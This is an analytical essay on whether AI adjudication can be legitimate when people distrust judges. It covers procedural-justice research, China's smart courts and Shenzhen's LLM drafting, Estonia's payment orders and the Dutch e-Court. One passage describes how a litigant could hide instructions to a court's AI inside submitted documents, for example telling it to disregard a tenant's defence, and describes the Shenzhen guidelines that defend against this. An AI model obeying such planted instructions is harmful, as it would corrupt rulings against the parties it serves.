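# Public legitimacy of AI adjudication when people distrust human judges

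## What makes a court legitimate, and what AI can do in one

AI adjudication is the use of an artificial intelligence system to decide a legal dispute, or to recommend or draft the decision. Courts in China, Estonia and other countries have begun to use such systems for parts of judicial work, usually to improve efficiency. Some people who distrust human judges support these systems for a different reason. They expect a machine to be fairer because it would have no friends or prejudices and could not be bribed.

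Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant for unpaid rent. She believes that the local judge, who lets out property himself, favours landlords. The court allows her either to keep her hearing before this judge or to have an AI system decide from the lease, the payment records and both sides' written statements. She picks the system. Her choice is evidence of what she believes about the judge and the system, but it doesn't show whether the system applies tenancy law correctly or whether her fellow citizens would endorse the way it treats tenants.

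### Two senses of legitimacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* separates a descriptive concept of legitimacy from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which owes most to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it hold certain beliefs about its authority and are willing to obey because of them. In *Author's Response*, the constitutional scholar Fallon (2020) divides normative legitimacy into moral and legal kinds. A judgment has moral legitimacy when it deserves respect, and typically obedience, even from people who think it mistaken. Its legal legitimacy depends mostly on the law's own criteria, which are partly independent of both morality and public opinion. Perceived legitimacy, then, is the public's belief that a court has the right to decide and should be obeyed, and normative legitimacy means deserving that belief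 on legal and moral grounds.

A court can have public acceptance without moral legitimacy, or the reverse. Fallon gives the example of the Nazi regime, which may have enjoyed considerable acceptance in 1930s Germany but had no moral legitimacy. A court that enforced the regime's race laws with general approval was in the same position. The US Supreme Court faced something like the reverse after *Brown v. Board of Education*, its 1954 ruling against racial segregation in public schools. Few lawyers today would deny that the ruling deserved obedience, but much of the white South refused to accept it, and about a hundred members of Congress signed a manifesto calling it an abuse of judicial power.

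Normative legitimacy does not require perfection. Fallon points out that no constitutional order has ever been perfectly just, and nobody can expect to agree with every ruling. He argues that people have grounds to respect a decision based on democratic authority, just results and fair procedure. An AI system is therefore not illegitimate just because it gets the tenant's case wrong, since human judges also make mistakes. A critic would have to show something more, for instance that nobody with democratic authority chose the rule the system applies, or that the system denies the tenant a fair process.

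### Procedural justice

Fair procedure is one of the grounds on which a court can deserve respect, and it also strongly influences whether people give it. Procedural justice is the fairness of how a court reaches a decision, as distinct from who wins. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, traces the research to the work of the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker in the 1970s. They asked American students to imagine conflicts and various ways of settling them, described without labels such as "judge" or "lawyer". A strong majority judged the adversarial arrangement fairest. The parties in that arrangement control the presentation of evidence and arguments but leave the decision to someone else.

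In 1980 Leventhal proposed a broader list of six criteria for fair procedures. Tom Tyler tested both accounts in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), using telephone interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. The weights in the table are standardised regression coefficients, which show how strongly people's ratings of a procedure's fairness varied with each criterion when the others were held constant.

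| Leventhal's criterion | Meaning | Weight in the Chicago interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment and outcomes across people, over time, or both | 0.04 (not statistically significant) |
| Bias suppression | The procedure prevents favouritism and other external biases | 0.30 for effort to be fair, 0.23 for honesty, 0.07 for absence of bias |
| Accuracy | The procedure yields decisions of objectively high quality | 0.17 |
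| Correctability | Opportunities exist to correct unfair or mistaken decisions | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | The people whom a decision affects take part in the process | 0.17 |
| Ethicality | The process accords with general standards of fairness and morality | 0.21 |

Together the criteria accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in the fairness ratings. Consistency carried almost no weight, although Tyler had expected it to matter because four earlier studies had found it the most important of Leventhal's six criteria. The ratings depended most on whether the officer or judge seemed to be trying to be fair, which is a judgment about motive. This casts doubt on the idea that a machine's uniformity will persuade people to accept it. Experiments on how people rate AI judges test that idea directly.

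But the Chicago result has limits. Fewer than a quarter of the interviewees had been to court; the others had called the police or been stopped by them. Those who had been to court cared more than the rest about accuracy, bias and the chance to correct errors. People who came away with a bad outcome did give consistency some weight, so if the tenant loses, she may well want to know whether other tenants in her situation lost too.

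Tyler argues that fair procedures lead people to obey because they make an authority seem legitimate. In an article for Court Review, the journal of the American Judges Association, he names four things that people look for. They want a voice, which is a chance to tell their side before the decision, and neutrality, which means decisions based on rules rather than personal opinions. They also want respect for themselves and their rights, and reason to trust the sincerity of the person in charge. People who find these things see the authority as more legitimate, feel more obliged to accept its decision, and keep to the decision for longer.

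MacCoun describes two explanations for this. The first, a theory Tyler developed with the psychologist Allan Lind, is that people judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them, so courtesy and a hearing matter to them beyond any effect on the result. The second, from later work by Lind and Kees van den Bos, is that people who cannot tell whether an outcome is fair use the fairness of the procedure as a substitute. Most litigants are in roughly that position, whether the judge is a human or a machine.

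Procedural fairness has a large measured effect on whether people accept a court's decision. Tyler's article in Court Review reports a survey in Los Angeles and Oakland that included 239 people who had dealt with a court. In predicting their willingness to accept the court's decision, the fairness of the procedure had a coefficient of 0.68, compared with 0.20 for the fairness of the outcome. Whether the outcome was favourable added almost nothing to the prediction.

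When the same California research measured compliance, MacCoun notes, the coefficients fell to 0.12 for trust in the authorities and 0.06 for fair treatment. Much of the field evidence is also correlational. It could mean that fair procedures lead people to see a court as legitimate, or that people who already accept a court find its procedures fair. MacCoun thinks both are true. A later meta-analysis of 64 studies, whose abstract appears in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018), found that procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance with the law all correlate with one another, though results varied widely between studies.

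Studies also differ on which part of procedure matters most. In Tyler's *Court Review* figures, voice and neutrality had the largest influence on how fair people thought a procedure was. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, an article in the Albany Law Review, looked instead at belief in the court's legitimacy, and found that it depended mostly on the impression that judges are trustworthy and care about the public, and less on voice or neutrality. If that is right, an AI system that persuades people it is neutral might gain less legitimacy from this than its supporters expect.

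None of these findings establishes whether a court deserves obedience, and Tyler has acknowledged this about his own theory. MacCoun describes a settlement conference where the lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse the terms because she wanted a proper hearing. So the judge put on a robe, brought her into an empty courtroom, and seated her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement, whose terms had been set before she spoke.

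### What shapes trust in courts

Most people form their view of the courts without having had a recent case, and those who have had one do not simply generalise from it. In Tyler's Chicago sample, 79 per cent said the authorities they had dealt with generally treat people unequally, but only 11 per cent reported bias in their own case.

De Micheli and Taylor (2022), in *Public Trust in Latin America's Courts*, asked whether better courts earn more trust. They distinguish trust from legitimacy, since a person can have little confidence in the judiciary and still think it a necessary part of democratic government. The tenant may be such a person, who distrusts the judge but still thinks a court should decide her case. De Micheli and Taylor combined 13 waves of the Latinobarómetro opinion survey, covering 18 countries between 2001 and 2016, with expert ratings of each country's rule of law and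 corruption.

Across the whole sample, the overall rule-of-law rating had no clear effect on trust in the judiciary, and the effect of corruption depended on which measure the researchers used. The pattern was much clearer among university-educated respondents, who trusted the courts more where the rule of law was strong and less where corruption was high. A university education raised or lowered trust by only about 3 to 6 per cent of the full scale, depending on the quality of a country's institutions.

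Among the broader public, trust in courts correlated with satisfaction with democracy and opinions about the economy, and most strongly with trust in the police. In 2002, the only year with suitable survey questions, people who thought a court had treated them unjustly trusted the judiciary less than people with no court experience did, but those who reported just treatment trusted it no more. The absence of a gain from just treatment is some evidence against Tyler's claim that fair treatment builds confidence, although a single survey from two decades ago is not enough to refute it. The data also do not show the direction of causation.

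If the Latin American pattern holds elsewhere, low public trust in judges is weak evidence that they are corrupt, and high public trust in an AI system would be weak evidence that it decides well. A poll of the tenant's neighbours would not establish that she is right about her judge, though she may be.

### Impartiality and value alignment

The tenant's complaint concerns impartiality, which means applying the same standard to every party without favour. An impartial AI system could still apply an unlawful standard. For example, where a statute lets tenants withhold rent for serious disrepair, the system might order the eviction of every tenant who is two months behind with the rent, including those whose landlords left the heating broken for a winter.

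This is a case of value misalignment, in which a system's decisions reflect different values from those of the law or the public it serves. The law can also differ from the public's values. If the statute made no allowance for broken heating, the system could apply it correctly and still produce evictions that most citizens would reject. Changing the statute would be the legislature's job, whereas a court should catch a system that ignores it.

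Fallon makes a parallel point about human judges. He can respect a ruling whose method he rejects if the method is reasonable and the judge applied it consistently and with integrity. A judge who consistently read the constitution through an authoritarian ideology would not deserve that respect.

Consistency can also conflict with good decisions. Tyler cites an argument from sentencing research that magistrates can fit a punishment to the individual offender only if they are free to give very different sentences for the same crime. Fallon thinks a judge's sense of justice in a single case should usually yield to consistent principle. Occasionally, though, a conviction about the right result is so firm that the principle has to change, as may have happened for some of the justices in *Brown*. That kind of correction depends on somebody seeing that a result is wrong. Comparing similar cases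 may reveal that a judge favours landlords, but it won't expose a bad rule that applies to everybody.

### Four degrees of automation

How far these concerns apply depends on how much of the decision a court hands over to AI. In *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, Flórez Rojas (2025) describes four degrees of automation, from research aids for judges to fully automated decisions. She takes up the philosopher John Danaher's worry that algorithmic systems leave people less room to take part in public decisions and to contest them.

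In its most limited role, AI searches for statutes and precedents, anonymises documents or sorts the case file, and the judge does the rest. In the tenant's case, it might find earlier rulings on disrepair. Even this gives AI some influence, because a judge is unlikely to apply a precedent that the search missed.

At the next level, AI recommends an outcome or drafts the judgment, but nothing takes effect until a judge adopts it. The decision legally belongs to the judge, but the judge's actual control over it depends largely on having the time and inclination to disagree. A judge who signs every draft leaves the choice of values to the system, though the public still sees a human court.

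A further step is to let AI decide cases subject to human review. Its ruling binds the parties unless a person changes it, on appeal or in a routine check. That review is then the only source of what Leventhal called correctability, the chance to have a wrong decision changed. If it happens only at a party's request, a tenant who has never heard of the disrepair rule has no reason to ask for a review.

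In the most extreme arrangement, AI issues a final ruling that no person can change. The people who run the system can correct the system only for later cases.

A tenant who doesn't want the local judge to decide her case needs an AI system that decides it instead. An AI drafting tool would leave her before the same judge, and so would human review if he is the reviewer.

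## How China's smart courts work

Chinese courts use AI at almost every stage of litigation, but a human judge gives the ruling. The policy term for them is "smart courts", meaning courts that use digital and AI systems for filing, case management, research and drafting. Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, introduced the term in January 2016, according to Chen and Li (2020) in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*

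China has no detailed national blueprint for smart courts. The central government mostly encourages their development, while local courts and companies build the systems, so the software may differ between Hangzhou and Beijing. Much of the information about these systems comes from the courts and vendors themselves, and Chen and Li suspect some exaggeration.

### Why the courts adopted AI

The most pressing reason was the caseload. Chinese courts accepted about 8 million cases in 2005 and 22.6 million in 2017. Meanwhile, the Supreme People's Court limited the share of court staff who may hear cases, hoping to raise the quality of judging, and the number of judges fell from 211,990 to 120,138. The court reported 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, 10.8 per cent more than the year before (最高人民法院, 2026).

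Officials also want similar cases to end the same way. The high court of Hainan province has encouraged its judges to use a system that produces a judgment from past decisions, and the Supreme People's Court praised this as a model for others.

Public credibility is another aim. The Supreme People's Court made public trust a main goal of its reform plan for 2014 to 2018, and since 2013 it has required courts to publish their judgments online, though publication has many gaps in practice. Chen and Li warn that such openness, even if "ultimately little more than a façade", might win trust for courts that lack competence and honesty. That would raise the courts' perceived legitimacy without improving their normative legitimacy.

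The last motive is control over local judges. Chen and Li note that leaders in Beijing have to get their decisions carried out across a vast territory and need a legal system that disciplines officials as well as citizens. Software that compares each ruling with earlier ones helps supervisors find judges who depart from the norm. Chen and Li think the technology spread because it suited a legal order that puts social stability first. They don't claim that the party-state designed it to control judges.

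### A civil case from filing to judgment

Suppose the landlord sues the tenant in a Chinese city for unpaid rent, and she replies that the heating was broken all winter.

A person considering a lawsuit can first consult a terminal in the courthouse. After the person fills in a questionnaire, the terminal estimates the risk of losing and lists the likely costs and the likely damage to relationships and reputation. It also cites relevant statutes and similar cases, and can write the complaint for free. The person still decides whether to sue or settle, but the forecast may strongly influence that decision. Chen and Li retell a Beijing newspaper's story about a company representative, Mr Zhang, who asked for mediation as soon as a terminal had rated his company likely to lose. When a dispute settles because of such a forecast, no judge rules on whether the forecast was right.

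The landlord can file in person or through the messaging app WeChat, and software routes the complaint to the court with jurisdiction, which decides whether to accept it. Courts used to ignore some complaints or keep asking for more documents, but since 2015 they have had to register every properly filed complaint and explain any refusal.

Software then reads the file. The high court of Zhejiang province has a virtual assistant for loan disputes, Xiao Zhi, which analyses the filings, summarises the points in contention, evaluates evidence and calculates awards. With its help, a judge can reportedly hear and decide a case in less than 30 minutes. In a rent case, the judge would still decide which facts the parties had proved. But a judge in a hurry may start from the summary, and if it leaves out the broken heating, that could hurt the tenant's case. Chen and Li quote a similar worry that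 Shanghai's 206 System, which sifts evidence, could filter out the one unusual element that determines the outcome.

To find precedents, judges can use a Supreme People's Court tool that recommends past cases with similar facts, disputes and statutes. They choose which ones to follow. Judges who have tried such tools complain that the results are coarse. Faxin, a research platform that the court developed with the company Gridsum, searches regulations, cases and academic work. Beijing's courts have used a system called Smart Judge that also recommends how to dispose of the case, so the judge may see a proposed outcome before deciding.

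At the hearing, speech recognition produces the transcript. Shenzhen's system also analyses what both sides say as they speak and flags points that remain unclear, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. Fu Luqi, a senior judge there, described a complex case in which it detected inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which led to further questions at the trial. The judge decides what to ask, but the flags could help the tenant if she has no lawyer and doesn't realise that the dates of her repair requests matter.

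The software then drafts the judgment. Newsgd reports that Shenzhen's system follows the Supreme People's Court's templates and has cut the time for preparing a document from an hour to less than five minutes. The judge reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and makes the ruling.

In some courts, the algorithms that find similar cases also run a final check on the ruling. If it falls outside the range of past rulings, they can issue an "abnormal judgment warning" that alerts a supervisor. Courts use these warnings mainly for criminal sentences, so a rent case may well not receive one. The judge still decides the case after a warning, but under a supervisor's scrutiny.

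### Liu and Li's study of Shenzhen

How much of a decision the judge really makes depends largely on how the opinion is drafted. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied drafting at a court in Shenzhen, a technology centre of 17 million people. The court systematically uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to generate judicial opinions. Liu and Li say it was arguably the first in the world to do so.

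Liu and Li found a regular pattern in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons to produce the final judgment. They expect this pattern to last however much the technology improves, because judges, not machines, are accountable for rulings.

Litigants have some protection against a model with bad values because the judge picks the winner. But this doesn't protect the tenant from a biased judge. If he sides with the landlord because he lets out property himself, the model will write competent reasons for his decision.

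Liu and Li fear that the exchange amplifies the judge's errors and biases, which would be worse. Drawing on behavioural research, they argue that a judge who has already decided receives a fluent argument for the decision and becomes more convinced that it was right. Writing the reasons by hand can have the opposite effect, because the judge may find halfway through that the argument doesn't hold and think again. A model that can argue for either side removes much of the difficulty that prompts this rethinking.

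They tested the idea in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence. Bias amplification is therefore a plausible risk, but their study doesn't establish it.

AI can also influence the judge's first decision. Before the judge makes it, Shenzhen's system may already have analysed the facts, listed the issues and found the precedents. Even a judge who follows Liu and Li's pattern exactly may therefore be relying on a software-generated account of the case.

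Liu has since written with Huijun Jia about how people value AI-written judicial reasoning. HKU Law's page *Prof. John Zhuang Liu* lists their 2026 article with the subtitle "Indistinguishable from Human, Devalued When Revealed". If people do think less of a judgment once they learn that AI drafted the reasons, a court that wants public acceptance has a motive not to tell them.

### What the Shenzhen figures measure

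The Shenzhen court credits its AI system with a large gain in output. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 (about 50 per cent) more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average in Guangdong, the surrounding province. The system covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal litigation, and the court said dozens more Chinese cities would introduce it.

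These figures measure only speed. A court could raise them by reading files less carefully, even if its judgments then contained more mistakes. To assess accuracy, someone would have to check a sample of judgments against the law and the evidence. The rate at which higher courts overturn judgments would be a cruder measure.

It is also unclear how much of the increase AI caused. Courts across China concluded 8.9 per cent more cases in 2025 than in 2024, so some growth would probably have happened without it. Newsgd reports that from July to September 2024, just after the system's launch, Shenzhen's courts concluded 31 per cent more civil and commercial cases than a year before, while the monthly average per judge rose by 48.5 per cent. If both percentages cover the same cases, about 12 per cent fewer judges were sharing the work, which accounts for part of the rise per judge. The baseline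 is also uncertain, because Newsgd puts the annual load in 2024 at nearly 600 cases per judge, but the court's later figures imply 495.

A judge with 744 cases a year has to finish about three every working day. Many of these are probably simple, but the judge still has an average of less than three hours to read the file, hold the hearing and write the judgment. That leaves little time to disagree with an AI draft.

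### The official limits

Chinese officials consistently say that AI may assist judges but not replace them. The Supreme People's Court adopted this principle in its December 2022 Opinions on how courts should use AI, according to Caixin's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). That year the court also promoted the technology, pledging to develop a better working system for judicial AI by 2025, with comprehensive use by 2030.

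Zhang Jun, the court's current president, repeated the limit before the national legislature on 9 March 2026. He said that development of AI-assisted trial systems must proceed steadily and prudently, that AI must keep its assistive role, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Liu Guixiang, a judge of the same court, had warned in September 2025 about bias, lack of transparency and privacy leaks (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*).

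Shenzhen has more detailed rules for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The city's intermediate court issued them in May 2026 with research institutes and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty. Meng and Liu (孟 and 刘, 2026) drafted the rules, titled *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (guidelines on the use of agent technology in the judicial field). Liu is apparently the same scholar who studied the city's use of language models.

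Under the guidelines, the judge must personally rule on the evidence, the facts, the law and the outcome, and the agent only carries out the judge's instructions. The guidelines prohibit agents from offering "adjudication suggestions" or generating a conclusion at one click, and they require the software to block requests for either. An agent that works through several steps must stop for human confirmation at every key decision. The drafters fear that judges will order finished judgments and weaken their own role. These rules would prohibit a court from running Smart Judge, the Beijing tool that recommends a disposition, as an agent.

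The guidelines also address ways a party could manipulate an AI without bribing it. A party can hide instructions to the AI in the documents, images or recordings it submits, or cite statutes and cases that don't exist. The landlord can't pay off the software, for example, but he could try to hide an instruction in his bank statements to disregard the heating. The guidelines therefore generally forbid courts to feed raw litigation papers into an agent, and they require agents to take the law from certified databases.

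These rules are weaker than national law. *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, a summary from the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data, presents them as a reference and roadmap for other courts. A rule that makes judges responsible for AI drafts gives them a reason to check the drafts, but it isn't evidence that they do.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued another document on AI, containing 24 articles. Caixin's *AI治理：最高法院裁判规则先行* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind from any country's highest court. The document covers lawsuits about AI, not judges' own use of it. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) lists cloned faces and voices, price discrimination by algorithm, and false information from chatbots among its subjects.

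### Local favouritism and central supervision

The tenant would still appear before the local judge, so a smart court can help her only by changing how he behaves. Supporters of central supervision think it could. Wang, whom Chen and Li interviewed, had lost her job on a pretext after becoming pregnant. She said employers frighten workers like her by claiming *guanxi*, or personal connections, in the courts. Such connections are worth less if software flags any ruling that departs sharply from similar cases to a supervisor in another city, who has no reason to protect the judge's friends.

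The technology may also restrain judges who push for settlements. Chinese courts evaluate judges partly by the share of their cases that end in mediation. Chen and Li describe how this can lead a judge in a loan case to hint to the defendant that a trial could bring higher damages, while telling the plaintiff separately that an award would be hard to enforce. A terminal's forecast doesn't depend on the judge's evaluation, but it comes from the court, which also wants settlements.

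Critics reply that this kind of supervision only moves discretion from judges to other people. Someone has to decide which cases count as similar, which past judgments go into the database and how large a departure triggers a warning. Higher courts make some of these choices and software firms make others, since many local courts have no adequate case-research system of their own and rely on commercial ones. A litigant who appeals a ruling can hardly challenge a warning threshold she has never heard of.

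Comparing a ruling with past judgments also assumes that those judgments were right. If most judges in a province ignore the rule on serious disrepair, eviction is the normal result, and the warning puts pressure on a judge who applies the statute.

Higher courts also have their own policies, which the public may not share. In 2003 the high court of Guangxi, a region in southern China, told the courts below it to temporarily turn away thirteen kinds of case. These included disputes over company-wide wage delays, which the court considered sensitive because they involved many people. With today's software, a higher court could enforce such an instruction more evenly, and anyone comparing the workers' cases would find no favouritism.

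The warnings may not reach anyone outside the judge's circle, though both sides of this argument tend to assume they do. Chen and Li describe courts that run the comparisons internally, and they cite a report that the platforms of different courts don't communicate with one another. If the warning goes to the president of the judge's own court, who may have the same friends, it will do little to reduce local favouritism. A careful judge can also avoid warnings altogether by believing the landlord's witnesses every time, because his evictions will then look ordinary.

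Chen and Li's article shows that courts have installed such systems, but it doesn't measure whether favouritism declined in those courts. The systems seem most likely to work against crude favours in matters that are easy to compare, such as the length of a sentence for a common crime. Comparing outcomes reveals much less in the many civil cases that depend on whom the judge believes.

### What Chinese internet users and litigants think

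Chen and Li also asked members of the public about legal technology. They surveyed 1,050 internet users in early 2020 and interviewed 114 randomly selected clients of a Shanghai legal aid clinic between late 2019 and early 2020. The table gives the main results.

| Question | Internet users | Legal aid seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Had they heard that courts publish judgments online? | 88.1% yes | 46 yes, 68 no |
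| Has publication increased public confidence in the justice system? | 90.8% yes, 4.5% no, 4.8% unsure | 83 of 110 yes |
| Would they like a machine to predict the outcome of their dispute? | 89.7% yes | No figure |
| Will big data and machine learning make legal outcomes more determinate? | 87.7% yes, 9.0% no, 3.3% unsure | No figure |
| If an algorithm and a lawyer disagreed, which would they trust? | Lawyer 56.0%, algorithm 26.0%, undecided 18.0% | Lawyer 49, algorithm 20, uncertain 34 |
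| Would they still hire a lawyer if a computer had drafted their complaint? | No figure | 43 yes, 28 no, 40 depending on the case |

Neither group represents China as a whole. City dwellers made up 93 per cent of the online sample, compared with about 74 per cent of Chinese internet users, and hardly any respondents were over 50. Some people may also have given politically safe answers, although Chen and Li let them skip any question. The answers date from early 2020, before courts began to use large language models.

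Those who trusted the algorithm over the lawyer often gave the same reason as supporters of AI adjudication. The internet users among them mentioned its impartiality and precision, and said a machine without interests or emotions was more objective. At the clinic, a young woman named Chen said lawyers "can be bought". People who preferred the lawyer thought a human considers the whole situation, or wanted to talk to someone face to face.

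But the survey didn't ask people to compare an AI system with a judge. Clients choose and pay their lawyers, so a person may trust her own lawyer's forecast over an algorithm's and still prefer an algorithm's ruling to that of a judge she thinks corrupt. Chen and Li also don't break down the answers by how much people trusted their local courts, so the survey can't show that people who distrust judges want AI to replace them. About a quarter of the internet users and a fifth of the legal aid seekers who answered did see software as the more impartial adviser.

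The interviews suggest that distrust can affect people's views differently. Qiang, an elderly woman with a family dispute, trusted the software because she believed the state had developed it, and expected it to be "a little fairer" than a lawyer. Chinese officials have tried to discourage a similar tendency to trust high-level administrators over low-level ones among people who take grievances to government petition offices. Tai, who had pursued a case against the authorities for eight years, thought courts were "rigged from start to finish" and didn't believe the official account of greater openness. State-approved software may reassure people who blame local officials, as Qiang's answer suggests, but it offers little to someone like Tai, who distrusts the whole system.

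## Estonia and other countries: what was announced and what is running

In China's smart courts, a judge still gives the ruling. Estonian courts issue one kind of order largely by computer. The best-known report of a state planning to have a machine give rulings was about Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, but that report was misleading. Arbitration bodies in the Netherlands and the United States have come closer to letting AI decide.

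### The Estonian "robot judge"

On 25 March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims under €7,000. Under the reported plan, both sides would upload documents and the AI would issue a decision, which either side could appeal to a human judge.

Other writers soon repeated the plan as fact. Sixteen days later, Vasdani (2019), in *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court*, told Canadian lawyers about the ministry's request and took it as further evidence that courts and governments were turning to AI. The Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* compared an "AI judge" in the Chinese city of Hangzhou to "the model presented by Estonia", although Estonia had no such model.

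The Estonian Ministry of Justice issued a correction to the Wired article on 16 February 2022, nearly three years after it appeared. In the ministry's statement, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), an official called the article misleading and said the public sector had never had such a project or even the ambition for one. The ministry was not developing an AI to replace human judges in small claims or any other court procedure. It had two machine-learning projects under way, one to transcribe hearings and the other to remove personal data from published decisions.

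In its denial, the ministry rejected the idea of a machine that weighs two sides of a dispute, but it did not object to a computer issuing enforceable orders when nobody disputes the claim. In the same statement, it described a plan to automate the country's payment-order procedure, which covered about half of all civil cases, and said the procedure might one day run autonomously.

### How an Estonian payment order works

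A payment order is a court order to pay a debt that the debtor has not contested. Estonia has had a semi-automatic procedure for such orders since 2006, according to the Estonian judge Härmand in *AI Systems’ Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (2023). The procedure now covers claims for money of up to €8,000 (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *Estonia*, 2026).

Suppose the landlord wants only his unpaid rent, not an eviction. He logs in to e-File, the national system for court documents, because the court accepts applications only there. He enters his own details and the tenant's, the sum he wants and what it is for. Wherever he lives, the application goes to a single department at Pärnu County Court.

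Software then generates and sends the documents and tracks the deadlines. Court staff determine whether the court has jurisdiction and make sure the papers reach the debtor. In 2022 the ministry said that staff also checked debtors' addresses by hand, but that nobody had to sign the automatically generated documents.

The tenant first receives a proposal that she pay, with a deadline for objecting. If she lets the deadline pass, the court issues the order, and the landlord can enforce it like a judgment. If she objects in time, the simplified procedure ends. The court closes the case if the landlord has asked for that. Otherwise the claim becomes an ordinary lawsuit, in which she can tell a judge about the broken heating.

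This is rule-based processing that a clerk could do more slowly. The order follows if the application is complete, the sum is within the limit and no objection has arrived by the deadline. The software does not assess whether the landlord is telling the truth or whether the law on disrepair excuses the tenant.

Estonian courts need to work faster because their caseload has grown. Net Group, a software company that wrote about AI for the courts' yearbook, notes that the number of civil cases had doubled in twenty years, mostly because of simpler debt claims, while the number of judges stayed the same.

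Even so, the procedure involves a value judgment, because it treats silence as acceptance of the debt, which disadvantages debtors who are ill or don't understand the letter. The legislature made this choice openly in a statute, so critics can read the rule and campaign to change it. A model trained on thousands of past judgments has no written rule for them to read.

The court notifies parties that their case is in an expedited procedure, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that the official description does not expressly state that the initial decision is semi-automated.

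Estonia's chief justice, Villu Kõve, said in 2020 that AI might one day resolve some standard matters from start to finish where the law leaves no discretion, with people involved only in disputes or appeals. Under the judiciary's development plan for 2024 to 2030, AI would first take over routine tasks such as translation, and later help analyse evidence and draft decisions in standardised cases. Judges would keep final responsibility. As of March 2026, the courts still used AI mainly for support tasks, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Their transcription system, Salme, is about 92 per cent accurate, and clerks correct its mistakes.

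Net Group also recommended caution and proposed automating steps such as summonses and fee checks before automating decisions. It described a French trial in which courts in Rennes and Douai tested a tool that calculated compensation for people who had lost their jobs. The project ended because the tool could not take account of all the circumstances or set fair amounts.

### e-Court in the Netherlands

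A Dutch arbitration service, e-Court, let software issue rulings, but only against people who failed to respond. In arbitration, the parties agree, often through a contract clause, that someone other than a state court will decide their dispute, and a court can then enforce the result.

The Dutch service e-Court opened in 2009 and from 2014 handled only debt collection. In *e-Court*, Netjes and Lodder (2019) put its caseload at 20,000 claims in 2017, with more than 40,000 expected in 2018. By January 2018, 94 per cent of Dutch health insurers had named e-Court in their standard terms. Health insurance is compulsory in the Netherlands, so few residents could avoid such a clause by choosing another insurer.

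A case began with a letter that gave the debtor one month to choose a state court instead. If the month passed without a reply, the debtor had from Monday morning to Friday afternoon to upload a defence. Anyone who wanted a hearing had to ask for it by five o'clock on Wednesday.

If the debtor did not respond, a program completed the case. It identified the parties, confirmed that e-Court had jurisdiction and had followed its own rules, selected a template and produced a signed award. It also screened the claim for signs of abuse, such as very old debts or unusually large sums. A human arbitrator had reviewed the company's standard terms beforehand but did not look at the individual claim. If the debtor responded, a human arbitrator decided the case.

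Netjes and Lodder accept that in the unanswered cases "the computer is the arbitrator", but add that this took little technology because the program simply awarded what the company had claimed. The company then needed a court's permission to enforce the award, which a judge usually gave after a brief check. Formally, software decided these cases subject to human review, but the decisions were about as mechanical as an Estonian payment order.

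In January 2018, debt advisers published a critical report on e-Court, and the press covered it. Frits Bakker, who chaired the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, called e-Court an opaque black box. Four months earlier, he had publicly argued that a robot judge could work fast, efficiently and cheaply. Courts stopped approving e-Court's awards pending a Supreme Court ruling on their validity, and e-Court suspended its work.

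The minister for legal protection raised further concerns in an April 2018 letter, which appears in *Rechtsstaat en Rechtsorde* (2018), a paper of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. He worried about fully automated judgments because a judgment often has serious consequences and a person's situation needs individual assessment. He also noted that it was unclear how far e-Court checked for unfair contract terms, and that only insurers could bring cases, so a patient whose insurer refused to reimburse a bill could not take that claim to e-Court.

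Netjes and Lodder defend the procedure and conclude that the objections were political, not legal. They compare it with state courts, which approve a claim after a minimal check when the debtor fails to appear. State courts examine such claims at random, whereas e-Court's program screened every one, so an invalid claim was probably less likely to succeed there. The comparison is reasonable, since an automated procedure should be judged against real courts, not ideal ones. But the assertion about error rates came from e-Court itself, and Netjes and Lodder give no count of wrong awards for either system.

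They also consider bias unlikely, because the program could do little except award a claim or reject it. That answers the worry that a judge might favour one debtor over another. The minister's point about insurers raises a different worry, that the service around the program could be open to only one side even if the program treats every debtor identically.

The service's finances raised a similar doubt. It charged €85 per case, but each award needed a court approval that cost €124. The service refused to explain how it covered the difference, and the only explanation Netjes and Lodder see is that its corporate clients paid. Although nobody could bribe the program, the company that ran it apparently depended on creditors for its income. Netjes and Lodder still judge the safeguards sufficient, partly because a debtor who distrusted e-Court could choose a state court.

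They also suspect the judges of self-interest. They cite a lawyer's estimate that Dutch courts made €200 million a year from about 400,000 undisputed debt cases, each of which cost €12 to handle and brought in €119 to €476 in fees. The estimate looks too high, since those figures give a profit of at most about €186 million. But the courts did have money at stake when they stopped approving a competitor's awards.

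In a test case in June 2018, the district court of Overijssel refused to enforce an award from e-Court, a service that critics had attacked as a robot judge. The court refused because of a human conflict of interest. The dispute involved a health insurer, e-Court's founder and her mother, and the arbitrator had not been impartial or independent. The court also declined to refer questions about the procedure to the Supreme Court.

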